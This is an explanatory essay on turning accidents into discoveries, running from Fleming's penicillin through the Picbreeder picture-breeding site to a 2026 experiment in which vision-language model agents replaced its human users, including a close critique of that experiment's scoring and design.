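# Turning accidental discoveries into sustained creative search: where people and AI systems differ

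## What it means to turn an accident into a discovery

Serendipity is making a valuable discovery that nobody planned. An accident supplies the material, and someone has to see its worth and develop it. Scientists and artists have long described parts of their work this way, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers ran experiments to test whether AI systems can make discoveries this way too. Many of these experiments involve open-ended search, which has no fixed target and aims to keep producing new and meaningful things. Penicillin is a useful first case because different people carried out different parts of the discovery, and the records show fairly well who did what.

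### Fleming's plate

In 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming was studying staphylococci, a common cause of infected wounds, at St Mary's Hospital in London. He kept culture plates on the bench and exposed them to the air when he examined them, and a mould settled on one of them. Fleming (1929), in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*, reported that the bacterial colonies around the mould had turned transparent and were evidently dissolving.

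Moulds often spoiled plates, and Fleming (1945) remarked in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, that an observant bacteriologist could hardly pass a week without seeing one microbe hold back another. He suspected that this familiarity had delayed the study of antibiotics. He said of his own part, "My only merit is that I did not neglect the observation." But he had some preparation, because in 1922 he had described lysozyme, a substance in tears and egg white that dissolves certain bacteria (mostly ones that do not infect people), and he could use much the same technique on the mould.

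Fleming grew the mould by itself, then in broth, and gave the name penicillin to the filtered broth. He tested a range of other moulds, including eight strains of *Penicillium*, and found only one that made the substance, which was identical in culture to the contaminant. A good sample still stopped staphylococci from growing when diluted 800-fold, but it had no effect on the typhoid group or the influenza bacillus. A rabbit tolerated a large injection of penicillin as well as one of plain broth.

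Fleming first found a use for penicillin in the laboratory. It suppressed the usual bacteria of the nose and throat but spared the influenza bacillus, so spreading a few drops over half a plate made that bacillus much easier to isolate. He and a colleague tried this on swabs from 25 nurses. In the summary of his 1929 paper, he also suggested that penicillin might serve as an antiseptic, which doctors could apply to infected areas or inject into them.

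Fleming's broth lost most of its power within two weeks, and he failed to concentrate the active substance. He later explained that he and his colleagues were bacteriologists and the problem needed chemists. A few trials on patients gave good but unremarkable results. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, records that Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, cured eye infections in newborn babies with penicillin in 1930, but Wainwright and Swan (1986), in *C.G. Paine and the Earliest Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy*, judge that neither Fleming nor anyone else much pursued its medical use before 1940.

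A team at Oxford did pursue it. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017), the biochemist Ernst Chain came across Fleming's paper and proposed to his supervisor, Howard Florey, that he try to isolate the compound. Chain purified it, Norman Heatley worked on growing the mould in quantity, and Florey oversaw the animal experiments. The team injected eight mice with streptococci and treated four. By the next morning the untreated mice were dead and the treated mice were alive. (Gaynes dates this to May 1939, but Henry's date of 1940 fits better with the team's announcement in *The Lancet* that August.) In February 1941 a policeman with abscesses all over his body improved within a day of his first dose, but died some weeks later because the supply had run out. American laboratories and drug companies solved the supply problem by using a more productive strain from a mouldy cantaloupe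 and growing the mould in deep, aerated tanks. By September 1943 they could meet the Allied forces' demands.

The word "discovery" covers at least three different achievements here. *Recognising* is seeing that a find is worth pursuing, as Fleming did. *Refining* is improving the find, as Fleming's tests and Chain's purification did. *Leaping* is moving from the find to something substantially different, in this case from a reagent for sorting bacteria on a plate to a medicine that works inside the body. Having the idea for a leap is different from making it, since Fleming published the idea eleven years before the Oxford team carried it out. The steps also don't follow a neat order. The Oxford team had to purify the substance before they could make the leap, and much more refining came afterwards.

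Historians have doubts about the accident itself. As Blake explains in *The Penicillin Myth* (2025), penicillin stops bacteria from rebuilding their cell walls as they grow, so it should have had no visible effect on mature colonies, and later researchers who added mould or penicillin to fully grown colonies saw none. Fleming's first notebook entry on the subject, dated 30 October 1928, also describes a planned experiment and was written nearly two months after he supposedly found the plate. Ronald Hare, who had worked in the same department, reproduced the result by putting mould and bacteria on a plate together and leaving it unheated at under 20 °C for several days, and he found a cool spell in the weather records that coincided with Fleming's holiday. Robert Root-Bernstein proposed instead that Fleming was testing moulds for lysozyme and noticed that one killed bacteria that lysozyme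 could not. Blake prefers Root-Bernstein's account because it requires much less luck. If it is right, preparation mattered more and chance less, but on either account Fleming recognised the find and tested it in 1929.

### Why the accident alone is not enough

Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754, from a tale about three princes of Serendip, for discoveries that people make by accident and sagacity while looking for something else. The sociologist Robert Merton brought it into social science. In 1948 he defined it as "observing an unanticipated, anomalous, and strategic datum" that then prompts new theory. In other words, the observation must come as a surprise, clash with what people expected, and matter for further work.

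In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) compared hundreds of examples from Merton's archive and sorted them by whether the researcher had a definite problem in mind and what the discovery ended up solving.

| | Solves the problem in hand, or one that already exists | Solves a different problem, or one that arises later |
|---|---|---|
| **Definite problem in mind** | *Mertonian*: Charles Goodyear, after ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove | *Walpolian*: Eduard Buchner, trying to extract proteins for immunisation, found that yeast extract without living cells still ferments sugar |
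| **No particular problem in mind** | *Bushian*: a chemist studying the general properties of sugar compounds noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin | *Stephanian*: a dropped flask held together because of a film inside it, and later became safety glass |

Penicillin would be a Walpolian discovery by Fleming's own account. It would be closer to Mertonian in Root-Bernstein's account, where Fleming was already looking for substances that dissolve bacteria and found a better one than he expected.

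Yaqub also describes four mechanisms: theory makes an odd result stand out; an observer has the skill or tools to see it; an error such as a spill or contamination produces it; and a network carries it to people who can use it. He thinks each is necessary to some degree and none is likely to be sufficient alone. One of his examples shows the difference between noticing something and recognising its value. At a lecture in 1912, the chemist William Ramsay passed electricity through newly discovered gases to show their colours to about 500 people, and only Georges Claude realised that the effect could be sold as lighting.

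### The claim about people and AI

In 2026 Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, described the same three steps after an experiment in which AI agents replaced the people who had once evolved pictures together on a website called Picbreeder. An *agent* is an AI model that acts over many steps and sees the result of each before it chooses the next. In *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, Sakana AI wrote that people appear "better at turning fortunate accidents into sustained creative discoveries". It said people see the promise in a surprise, improve on it, and go on from there to a more distant idea. According to the company, the agents also spot interesting patterns much of the time, but they are more likely to become "trapped" in them. It says its researchers do not fully understand what enables people to turn accidents into discoveries, or which ingredient current AI systems lack.

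"Trapped" could describe two different problems. An agent might overrate an ordinary find and keep returning to it, which is a failure of recognising. Or it might judge the find correctly and refine it well but fail to move on, which is a failure of leaping. Better judgement would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

### How a search gets stuck

Any searcher with limited time has to divide it between *exploration*, trying unfamiliar options, and *exploitation*, working with options that have already proved good. A searcher who exploits too much can miss discoveries without noticing. Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Operationalizing Serendipity* that automated laboratories built for efficiency can miss important findings unrelated to the hypothesis under test.

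Suppose ten places in a row have heights 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 1, 4, 8, 9 and 7. A searcher starts at the first place, sees only the places next to it, and moves whenever one of them is higher. It climbs from 1 to 3 to 5 and is trapped there, because the places on either side are lower. The 5 is a *local optimum*, a result that no small change improves, though better ones lie further away. To walk to the 9, the searcher would first have to go down through 4, 2 and 1.

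Now suppose the searcher can make one jump to a place chosen at random. The last five places all lie on slopes that lead up to the 9, so if it climbs as far as it can before comparing the result with its old 5, it will reach the 9 five times in ten. If it compares as soon as it lands, and goes back when the new place is lower, it will reach the 9 only three times in ten, because it abandons the landings at 1 and 4. So some of the value of a jump depends on refining what one lands on before judging it. Penicillin in the 1930s was in a similar position. It already worked well as a laboratory reagent, but as a medicine it was weak, unstable and hard to make.

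If a hundred searchers all start among the first five places and only ever climb, they all finish at the same 5 and together produce a hundred copies of one result. Researchers call a system's tendency to produce many near-copies of a few things *mode collapse*. The term describes the system's output as a whole, and it can apply to an AI model that isn't climbing any hill, because training can make a few answers much more likely than all the others.

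To judge whether one item is a near-copy of another, researchers measure their similarity using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes for an image or text so that similar items lie close together. Two pictures of foxes should get similar lists, while a picture of a teapot should get a rather different one. Researchers can also use embeddings to calculate how widely a collection spreads, which they call its *coverage*.

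### Scoring a search that has no target

The row of ten places came with a list of heights, but an open-ended search has no such list. On their project page for *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) distinguish creativity from work towards an objectively verifiable goal, because the end product of a creative process is often inconceivable at the start. If so, nobody can measure how close a searcher is to it.

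Researchers therefore use imperfect substitutes. One is coverage, which increases with any kind of difference, so a pile of meaningless textures could score well if the embedding model places them far apart. Another, which Earle and colleagues also use, measures how close a collection comes to depicting a fixed list of concepts. This gives more weight to meaning, but it brings back a sort of target and doesn't count anything that has no name yet.

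A third substitute is novelty. Yao and colleagues built a system that turns laboratory observations into claims, searches the published literature for each claim, and scores it from 1, for textbook knowledge, to 5, for a finding that challenges established theory. On this scale, the claim that one microbe had inhibited another would probably have scored near the bottom in 1928. Penicillin stood out for its strength and its harmlessness to animals, which Fleming learned about only by testing it, after he had decided that the plate was worth pursuing.

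Whether an accident counts as a discovery also depends on when someone judges it. Yaqub gives the example of Teflon, which Roy Plunkett found while looking for a refrigerant. It was at first too expensive to use, then was used for gaskets in the atomic bomb project, and decades later was used in kitchens. Someone assessing penicillin in 1936 would have seen a promising find that had not led to anything. Experiments with AI agents generally run for a fixed number of steps, so a find that would have become useful only after the last step doesn't count.

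Luck also complicates the comparison. Sand (2019), in *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?*, quotes a biographer's list of seven chance events behind Fleming's discovery and points out that an equally skilled scientist without that luck would have won nothing. One success or failure is therefore weak evidence of ability, and a fair test needs many attempts by both people and AI systems. The historical record doesn't provide these for people because it consists mostly of successes. Yaqub does mention some misses. For example, a master's student named Scott reported that a secretion of the pancreas controls sugar metabolism, but Scott's supervisor dismissed the observation. Nobody knows how many such cases there were, and famous stories like Fleming's probably make people look more reliable at following up accidents than they are.

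Fleming recognised penicillin and developed it part of the way, and others needed more than a decade to do the rest. An AI agent that finds something, develops it a little and stops has done roughly what Fleming did, so it would be unfair to judge it against everyone who worked on penicillin between 1928 and 1943.

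## Picbreeder with human users

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures, much as people breed dogs, and published the results for others to continue breeding. Kenneth Stanley's group at the University of Central Florida built it. It opened on 1 August 2007, according to *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), and went offline around 2016. The server stored the parentage of every published picture, a more complete record than all but a few scientific discoveries have left, so researchers can trace a discovery back through its ancestors, including those that looked unremarkable at the time.

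### How a small network draws a picture

Picbreeder stored each picture as a small network of mathematical functions, called a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), rather than as a grid of pixels. The network takes in a point's horizontal coordinate x, vertical coordinate y and distance d from the centre of the picture, and outputs the point's hue, saturation and brightness. The computer runs the network once for every pixel to draw the picture.

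Each node in the network multiplies each number it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and applies one function to the sum. The function may be a sine, a cosine, a bell-shaped Gaussian, an S-shaped sigmoid, or the identity, which leaves the sum unchanged. These functions make some patterns very easy to draw. For example, a node that applies the Gaussian 2e^(−x²) − 1 to x alone gives the same value, about 0.56, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so whatever the network builds from that node and y will be symmetric from left to right. Similarly, a sine produces repetition.

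This bias towards regular patterns helps because almost all possible pictures are noise. There are roughly 10 to the power of 1,444,944 possible 500 by 400 pixel pictures in 24-bit colour, and choosing pixels at random gives static. Random CPPNs give smoother and more structured shapes, but the samples that Secretan and colleagues generated did not resemble anything either, so somebody still had to choose among the images.

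### Breeding, publishing and branching

A visitor who started from scratch saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a small random network, and picked one or more as parents. The program then made the next *generation* of 15 by randomly mutating the parents' networks (and mixing them, if there were several). A slider set the strength of the mutations. Visitors could also step back a generation, ask for a fresh set, or switch colour on and off. When they liked a picture enough, they published it for others to see and rate.

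Anyone could then start from that published picture instead of from scratch, which the site called *branching*. The original stayed unchanged, so several people could take it in different directions and an unsuccessful branch did no harm. In earlier systems where a person guided the evolution, users usually tired after 10 to 20 generations, before much had appeared. The Living Image Project put every step to a vote, but completed only 25 generations in 14 months. Branching let generations accumulate across users, even when each person contributed only a few.

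The mutations came from a version of *NEAT* (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT changes a network's wiring as well as its weights. Picbreeder's first networks had one hidden node and five connections, and the networks grew over the generations as occasional mutations added a connection or split an existing one with a new node. The search therefore began with simple patterns and reached complicated ones only by adding to something a user had already picked. NEAT also numbers each new part when it first appears, so the program can line up the matching parts of two parents before mixing them.

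Ordinary NEAT protects variety by dividing its population into species. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) explain in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* that Picbreeder left this out because users chose the parents directly. The users' differing tastes kept the pictures varied.

### How long people kept at it

The surviving dataset holds the lineages of 9,758 published pictures. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) dates the site's launch to 2008 and reports that the sessions behind these pictures had a mean length of 21.96 generations and a median of 11. About 71% lasted 20 generations or fewer, but a small number of people went on for a very long time, and the longest session lasted 765. These figures exclude sessions that ended without a published picture, so they can't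 show how often people gave up.

Picbreeder users built long lineages of pictures through a series of short sessions. In August 2010, when the site had over 7,500 pictures, Secretan and colleagues found that 88.1% of them branched from another picture. The average picture had 151 generations behind it, spread over nearly ten earlier sessions. Fewer than 2% of the 763 pictures in the site's "top-rated" category had taken 20 generations or fewer in total. However, a picture's rating was only weakly correlated with its number of generations (0.088).

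It is unclear whether users could tell a promising parent from a poor one. Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for all pictures, but about four times as many users branched from them, which could account for the whole difference. Most top-rated pictures did not have a top-rated parent, so if the site had kept only its most popular pictures, it would have lost the starting points of most of its later successes.

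The community was also small. Just over 500 people had registered by 2010. One of them had published more than 2,500 pictures, and the ten most productive users had made over half of the top-rated pictures. Picbreeder's results come from a few hundred volunteers, some of them very devoted, so they are not a reliable measure of what people in general can do.

### The skull and its ancestors

The site's most famous picture is a skull that took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and nobody could have predicted a skull from them. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and a rough face with eyes and a mouth came before anything like a skull. Other pictures have similar histories, including a car descended from a face, an eye and a frog.

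Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, conclude that the people who contributed to the skull's lineage chose each picture because it appealed to them, since none was looking for a skull. In Woolley and Stanley's experience, newcomers who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly usually failed, while those without a plan often bred something attractive within 10 to 30 generations.

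Recognising, refining and leaping all occur in Picbreeder, but they are divided among different users and the software. Random mutation produced the accidents. A user recognised one, refined it for perhaps a dozen generations and published it, and a later user with other interests took it in a different direction. The images may have gone from doughnut to skull without any one user making a long leap, much as no one person took penicillin from Fleming's plate to the factory.

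### Aiming straight at the skull

Woolley and Stanley then tried to breed six Picbreeder pictures on purpose. They used the site's software but replaced the human user with an automatic score for how closely each candidate matched the target. Every target was reachable, because the same kind of network had already drawn it. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

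The score compared brightness at each point of a 128 × 128 grid, and also the change in brightness between neighbouring points. A difference of size δ earned a penalty of 1 − e^(−5δ), the program averaged the penalties into an error E, and the fitness was 1 − E². A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75. Woolley and Stanley equate this with an average error of 5.75%, but the formula gives that figure only if E is not squared. With the square, a uniform error of nearly 14% would pass, so the threshold may have been easier to meet than they thought.

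| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Original network (functions, connections) | Successful runs out of 20 | Mean generations in successful runs | Re-evolved network (functions, connections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6, 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5, 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7, 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3, 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10, 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 18, 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9, 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25, 75 | 0 | – | – |
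| Skull | 74 | 23, 57 | 0 | – | – |

The 20 skull runs produced 90 million candidates in total, and none came close to matching the skull. Faulty scoring probably wasn't the cause, because when Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the Simple target and let evolution tune only the five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

Their explanation is that the objective was *deceptive*. A deceptive objective rewards steps that lead away from the goal. Joel Lehman and Stanley describe it as "actively pointing the wrong way". In the earlier example of ten places in a row, a climber stuck at height 5 had to go down before it could reach the 9. In the search for a skull, height corresponds to how much a picture resembles a skull. A doughnut scores badly, so the program discards it in favour of a grey smudge with dark patches in roughly the right places,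 and then improves the smudge. The picture called Eye shows this most clearly. On Picbreeder, about the first seven generations looked nothing like an eye. The ancestors in the one successful automatic run did resemble an eye, and that run took 4,840 generations.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a less crude score would not have helped, because a more accurate measure of resemblance would rate the doughnut even lower. That seems right for any measure of how alike two pictures look. A score that rewarded symmetry first and eye sockets later might do better, but its designer would already need to know which features to reward and in what order.

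Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as a target because Picbreeder users had already found it, and they concede that a person trying to breed it again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. The experiment therefore shows that selecting images for their resemblance to a goal is a poor way to reach it, for people and programs alike, not that people beat the algorithm at the same task. Users were good at finding worthwhile images that they hadn't set out to find.

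The successful runs produced larger networks than the originals, usually with two to four times as much structure. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the objective, which rewards patching one part of the picture at a time. But NEAT adds structure as evolution proceeds, and on Picbreeder itself network size had a correlation of about 0.95 with the number of generations. Some of the extra structure may therefore come from running for thousands of generations.

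### Later ways to reach the same pictures

Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, admit that the interpretation of their result was controversial because it seemed to leave only two options: searching for novelty alone, which can get lost in large spaces, or relying entirely on people, who tire. They combined the two in a task where simulated robots had to get through mazes with misleading dead ends. A person picked promising behaviours, and an automatic search for novelty generated new ones from them. This solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. The result is consistent with Picbreeder, where people select from random variations, though a maze has a definite exit and a picture archive has no such goal.

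Other researchers kept the target but changed which solutions the search discards. *Quality diversity* algorithms keep a large collection of different solutions, each good of its kind, so the best doughnut picture is kept even if it looks little like the target skull. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, proposed that such algorithms would keep the intermediate steps that a direct search discards. They tested one, MAP-Elites, on evolving a target picture, and Earle and colleagues count the result as an improvement on single-objective evolution. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) objects that such comparisons use only single-objective methods, and that few studies have compared quality diversity with methods that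 pursue several objectives at once. Part of the gain might come from having more than one way to score well.

The most direct reply came from experiments with *gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, which calculates how changing each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to train networks to copy the skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. The copies were nearly perfect, so the skull can be reached as a target, though the method needed a suitable network. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the skull's own sparse, irregular wiring. It succeeded only after Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as a conventional one, with every node in a layer connected to every node in the next, and started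 again from random weights.

### Two identical skulls

Since the evolved network and the trained one now had the same layout and drew the same picture, Kumar and colleagues could compare their internal workings. Each node in a CPPN produces a value at every point in the image, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too.

In the evolved skull network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Separate nodes corresponded to the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The trained copy was a patchwork of irregular, high-frequency patterns, and the image became symmetrical only at the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a *unified factored representation*, in which the network encodes each regularity once and represents different features separately. They call the second a *fractured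 entangled representation*.

They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The apple networks showed a similar contrast, and a single weight in the evolved version swung the stem from side to side.

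A Picbreeder user who branched from the evolved skull would probably see 15 variations worth choosing between, while one who branched from the trained copy would probably see 15 damaged skulls. Even when two pictures are identical, how far someone can build on them therefore depends partly on how each was made.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of events explains the difference. The skull's lineage had symmetry before it had a face, so everything later was built on that symmetry, whereas gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, with nothing favoring symmetry first. Users' choices probably reinforced this. As Huizinga, Stanley and Clune point out, people are unlikely to publish descendants of a picture if they can't evolve anything interesting from it, so the lineages that continued were those that produced interesting variations.

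Kumar and colleagues address several objections. To check whether the trained network was just as orderly when viewed through combinations of nodes instead of single nodes, they recombined each layer's activity along its main directions of variation, which made the patterns slightly tidier. They also changed weights along random directions, which still ruined the trained skull but spared the evolved one. To check whether the unusual mixture of functions was to blame, they examined networks with only the standard ReLU function (which turns negative values into zero), and these were also disorganised. They chose which weight changes to illustrate, but published all of them.

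Other objections are harder to answer. The comparison rests on judging three pictures by eye, and those pictures are among the site's best. The evolved networks also differ from the trained ones in two ways, since they had no target and grew through NEAT, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Earle and colleagues raise the same problem about a skull that their AI agents evolved, whose internal structure fell somewhere between those of the Picbreeder and trained networks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of a target matters more, and cite the bloated networks from 2011. But the 2011 runs never reached the skull, so there is no skull that NEAT evolved with the skull as its target to compare with the original.

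Kumar and colleagues also suggest that large language models may be similarly fractured. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether its internal representations became more unified or its training simply covered more cases. Their argument from a network that draws one picture to a model trained on a large part of the internet relies mostly on analogy.

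A follow-up suggests that open-ended search may not be the only way to get orderly networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a picture and a second to compress the first one's internal activity. They rewarded the first both for drawing the picture correctly and for being easy to compress. Gradient descent then produced a butterfly whose internal patterns respected its symmetry much better than those of an ordinary trained copy. Stanley is a co-author, as he is of most of the work on Picbreeder's networks.

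Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a small network, similar to a language model, that was learning division modulo 97. Such a network can memorise its examples long before it learns the general rule. With the extra reward, it learned the rule in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. This suggests that a regular internal structure helps a network to generalise. They leave to further research whether it also helps a network to produce anything new.

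## Picbreeder with AI agents in place of people

On Picbreeder, the software supplied the variations, and people chose which picture to start from, which mutants to breed and what to publish. Earle and colleagues gave those choices to a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. They copied the rest of the site as closely as they could. They wanted to recreate the conditions in which people had made their discoveries, then change one condition at a time to see which ones mattered. The main experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025.

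### A session, step by step

An agent begins by looking at 100 pictures from the shared archive. It can branch from one of them or start from scratch, and it then breeds pictures with the same controls as a human visitor, including one that limits mutations to colour or structure. Each new set of 15 pictures includes exact copies of the parents, so an agent can keep a picture by choosing it again. It explains each decision in a sentence or two. After 20 generations it must publish one picture and give it a title.

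Ten agents worked at a time on the same archive. Every session used a fresh copy of the model with no knowledge of earlier sessions, and within a session the agent saw only the current step and the one before it. Each run had 2,000 sessions, so it produced 2,000 pictures over about 40,000 generations. Earle and colleagues did six runs, each with different random numbers, and reported the averages.

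The copy differs from the original in at least one technical respect. Earle and colleagues' list of functions for the networks' internal nodes omits the Gaussian, which gave the original networks an easy way to produce left-right symmetry. The list does include the cosine, which also has the same value at x and −x, so the change probably matters little.

The fixed session length matters more. At first the agents could publish whenever they liked, and they published quickly and ended their sessions. In early tests they also published near-identical pictures in quick succession, even after a warning not to and even when they could see the whole session. Earle and colleagues then fixed sessions at 20 generations, close to the human mean, although human sessions varied enormously in length. The rule probably makes the agents look better by stopping them from quitting early, but it also prevents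 them from spending 200 generations on something promising. Earle and colleagues suspect that this limits how open-ended their system can be, but they kept the rule because it makes archives of the same size comparable.

### The instruction to find familiar objects

The agents' instructions also included a goal: "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." This loosely defines progress, although Sakana AI wrote in its announcement that the experiment had no explicit definition of progress. Sakana AI also wrote, correctly, that there was no target image.

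Picbreeder's visitors had no such goal. A surviving copy of the site has a category for abstract pictures alongside animals and faces, and one of its tips is simply to select parents and press "evolve". Having a goal could hurt the agents, since Woolley and Stanley found that newcomers who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly usually failed, but "familiar objects" is a much looser aim. An agent can switch from a bird to a car and still follow the instruction, and some of the skull's ancestors, such as the doughnut and the dish, would just about have satisfied it. The more likely problem is that an agent will pass over a pattern that doesn't resemble anything familiar, which a person might have kept because it was attractive.

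The instructions also set quotas for colour. Agents were to work in greyscale about 78% of the time, while 64% of the final archive was to be in colour. Such exact figures presumably come from the human data.

### Which pictures the agents get to see

The 100 pictures at the start of a session come in five sets of 20: the highest rated, the highest rated of the 100 newest, those that agents have branched from most often, the newest, and a random selection. Picbreeder's home page had similar categories with eight pictures in each, and visitors could click to see more.

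The model also rates the pictures. Once the archive holds 100 of them, a fresh copy of the model scores a sample on a scale of 1 to 5 after every five publications, or about 380 times in a run. The program draws this sample from the same five categories.

This arrangement could reinforce itself. In an archive of nearly 2,000 pictures, an ordinary older picture has about a 1% chance of appearing in the random set, whereas each of the 20 most-branched pictures appears every time. Even if agents chose at random from what they saw, they would branch from a most-branched picture about a hundred times as often as from an ordinary one, and each new branch would help it stay in the top 20. The ratings could have a similar effect, because the model sees the top-rated pictures again in every round and nothing prompts it to rate them differently.

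This is an inference from the design, because Earle and colleagues varied the agents but not the sample, so their experiments can't show how much the sample contributes. The original site could feed back on itself in the same way, yet people still produced a varied archive. They had different tastes and could look beyond the front page. When copies of one model with the same instructions make all the choices and ratings, there is much less to counteract an early favourite.

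### Four ways to score an archive

*Semantic Recall* measures how well an archive depicts a fixed list of 1,824 nouns and noun phrases from THINGS, a collection of object images. The SigLIP 2 model computes embeddings for both pictures and words, so the embedding of a teapot picture should be close to that of the word "teapot". For each entry on the list, the program finds the closest picture in the archive, then combines the results for all entries.

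The Semantic Recall figures are almost certainly average best similarities, with higher being better, although Earle and colleagues describe the score as a distance. Their paper defines it as a cosine distance summed over the nouns, and their project page calls it a mean distance. A smaller distance means a closer match, yet they treat higher scores as better. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so a distance of 0.08 would mean a similarity of 0.92, an almost perfect match. An archive built by random choices, at 0.080, would also have scored better than the human archive, at 0.089. An appendix describes a companion score as the average of the best similarity between each picture and any noun, and presents it as the mirror image of Semantic Recall.

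Suppose the list had only two nouns, "skull" and "teapot". If the archive's best skull has a similarity of 0.12 to its noun and its closest match to a teapot has 0.04, the score is their average, 0.08. Fifty more skulls will raise the score only if one of them matches "skull" better than the current best, but one clear teapot will raise it.

The two coverage scores measure how spread out the pictures in the archive are, without using the list. *Visual coverage* uses embeddings of the pictures themselves, from a version of SigLIP 2 that its developers adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. For *semantic coverage*, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each picture and another model computes embeddings of the captions. Each score is a *covering radius*. The program picks 100 representative pictures that lie far apart, then finds the smallest radius at which spheres of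 that radius around them contain every picture in the archive.

Suppose the program picks three representatives from six pictures whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 10. It starts from a random picture, say the one at 0, and adds the picture furthest from it, at 10. It then adds the picture furthest from its nearest representative, which is the one at 6, a distance of 4 from 10. With representatives at 0, 6 and 10, the picture at 2 is the furthest from its nearest representative, so the covering radius is 2.

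An archive with three pictures at 0, two at 5 and one at 10 has a radius of 0 because every picture has a representative at its exact position, although the archive stretches as far as the first one. A hundred tight clusters of near-copies would also score close to zero. But the number of copies doesn't affect the radius. Adding a thousand pictures at 2 to the first archive wouldn't change its score, so an archive could contain many foxes and still score well if the rest of it were varied.

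The last score, *tree balance*, measures how evenly a family tree branches. Lemant, Le Sueur and colleagues designed it for evolutionary trees in *Robust, Universal Tree Balance Indices* (2022). It is 1 if every branching point divides its descendants equally and 0 if the tree is a single unbranched line. In the software documentation *Calculate tree balance index J1*, a perfectly symmetrical tree with 16 tips scores 1, and a 16-tip tree in which a single tip splits off at a time scores 0.47. A higher score isn't necessarily better here, since picking parents at random gives a well-balanced tree.

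### How the agents compared with people and with chance

Earle and colleagues compared the agents with the human archive and with a baseline in which a program made every choice at random. The human scores presumably cover the first 2,000 publications, the point at which the team also sampled the human pictures. The last column shows the agents' gain over the random baseline as a share of the human gain.

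| Score | Random choices | AI agents | People | Share of the difference closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Recall | 0.080 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 78% |
| Visual coverage | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.681 | 3% |
| Semantic coverage | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.730 | 11% |
| Tree balance | 0.540 | 0.235 | 0.363 | – |

The 78% is a rough figure because the published scores are rounded to three decimal places, and rounding alone would allow anything from about 67% to 89%. The agents' lead over random choice on this score is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. On the two coverage scores, the lead is smaller than its standard error, so there is no clear evidence that the agents' archives were more spread out than the random ones.

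The AI archives did not look like the random ones, though. Random choices produce blobs and textures that an embedding model places quite far apart, so random selection scored 0.612 for visual coverage, close to the human score of 0.681. The people's archive was both recognisable and varied, while the agents' archives were mostly just recognisable.

The prompt could explain part of this pattern. The agents were told to aim for images that resemble familiar objects, and they scored well on that measure, but they were not told to seek variety. A person with the same instructions might also have bred one good fox after another. Earle and colleagues added a request for novelty in one of their experiments with memory, but they report no run without the goal of familiar objects. That run would be the most useful addition to the experiment because it would show whether the agents find images they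 like without being told what to look for.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the AI pictures and wrote the captions, so its captions were likely to match what another copy had identified in a picture. This might have favoured the agents slightly, but semantic coverage was still barely above chance.

The agents scored below both people and chance on tree balance. Earle and colleagues infer that the agents repeatedly branched from the same few pictures and rarely started from scratch. This could result from the feedback in the 100-picture sample or, more simply, from one model with one set of preferences repeatedly making the same choice from similar sets of pictures.

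### Foxes and fishbones

The runs almost always filled up with dozens of trivial variations on the same form, particularly fox-like shapes and fishbones. These turned up repeatedly even among the 100 representative pictures, which the program picks to be as different from one another as possible, so the rest of the archives probably hold many more.

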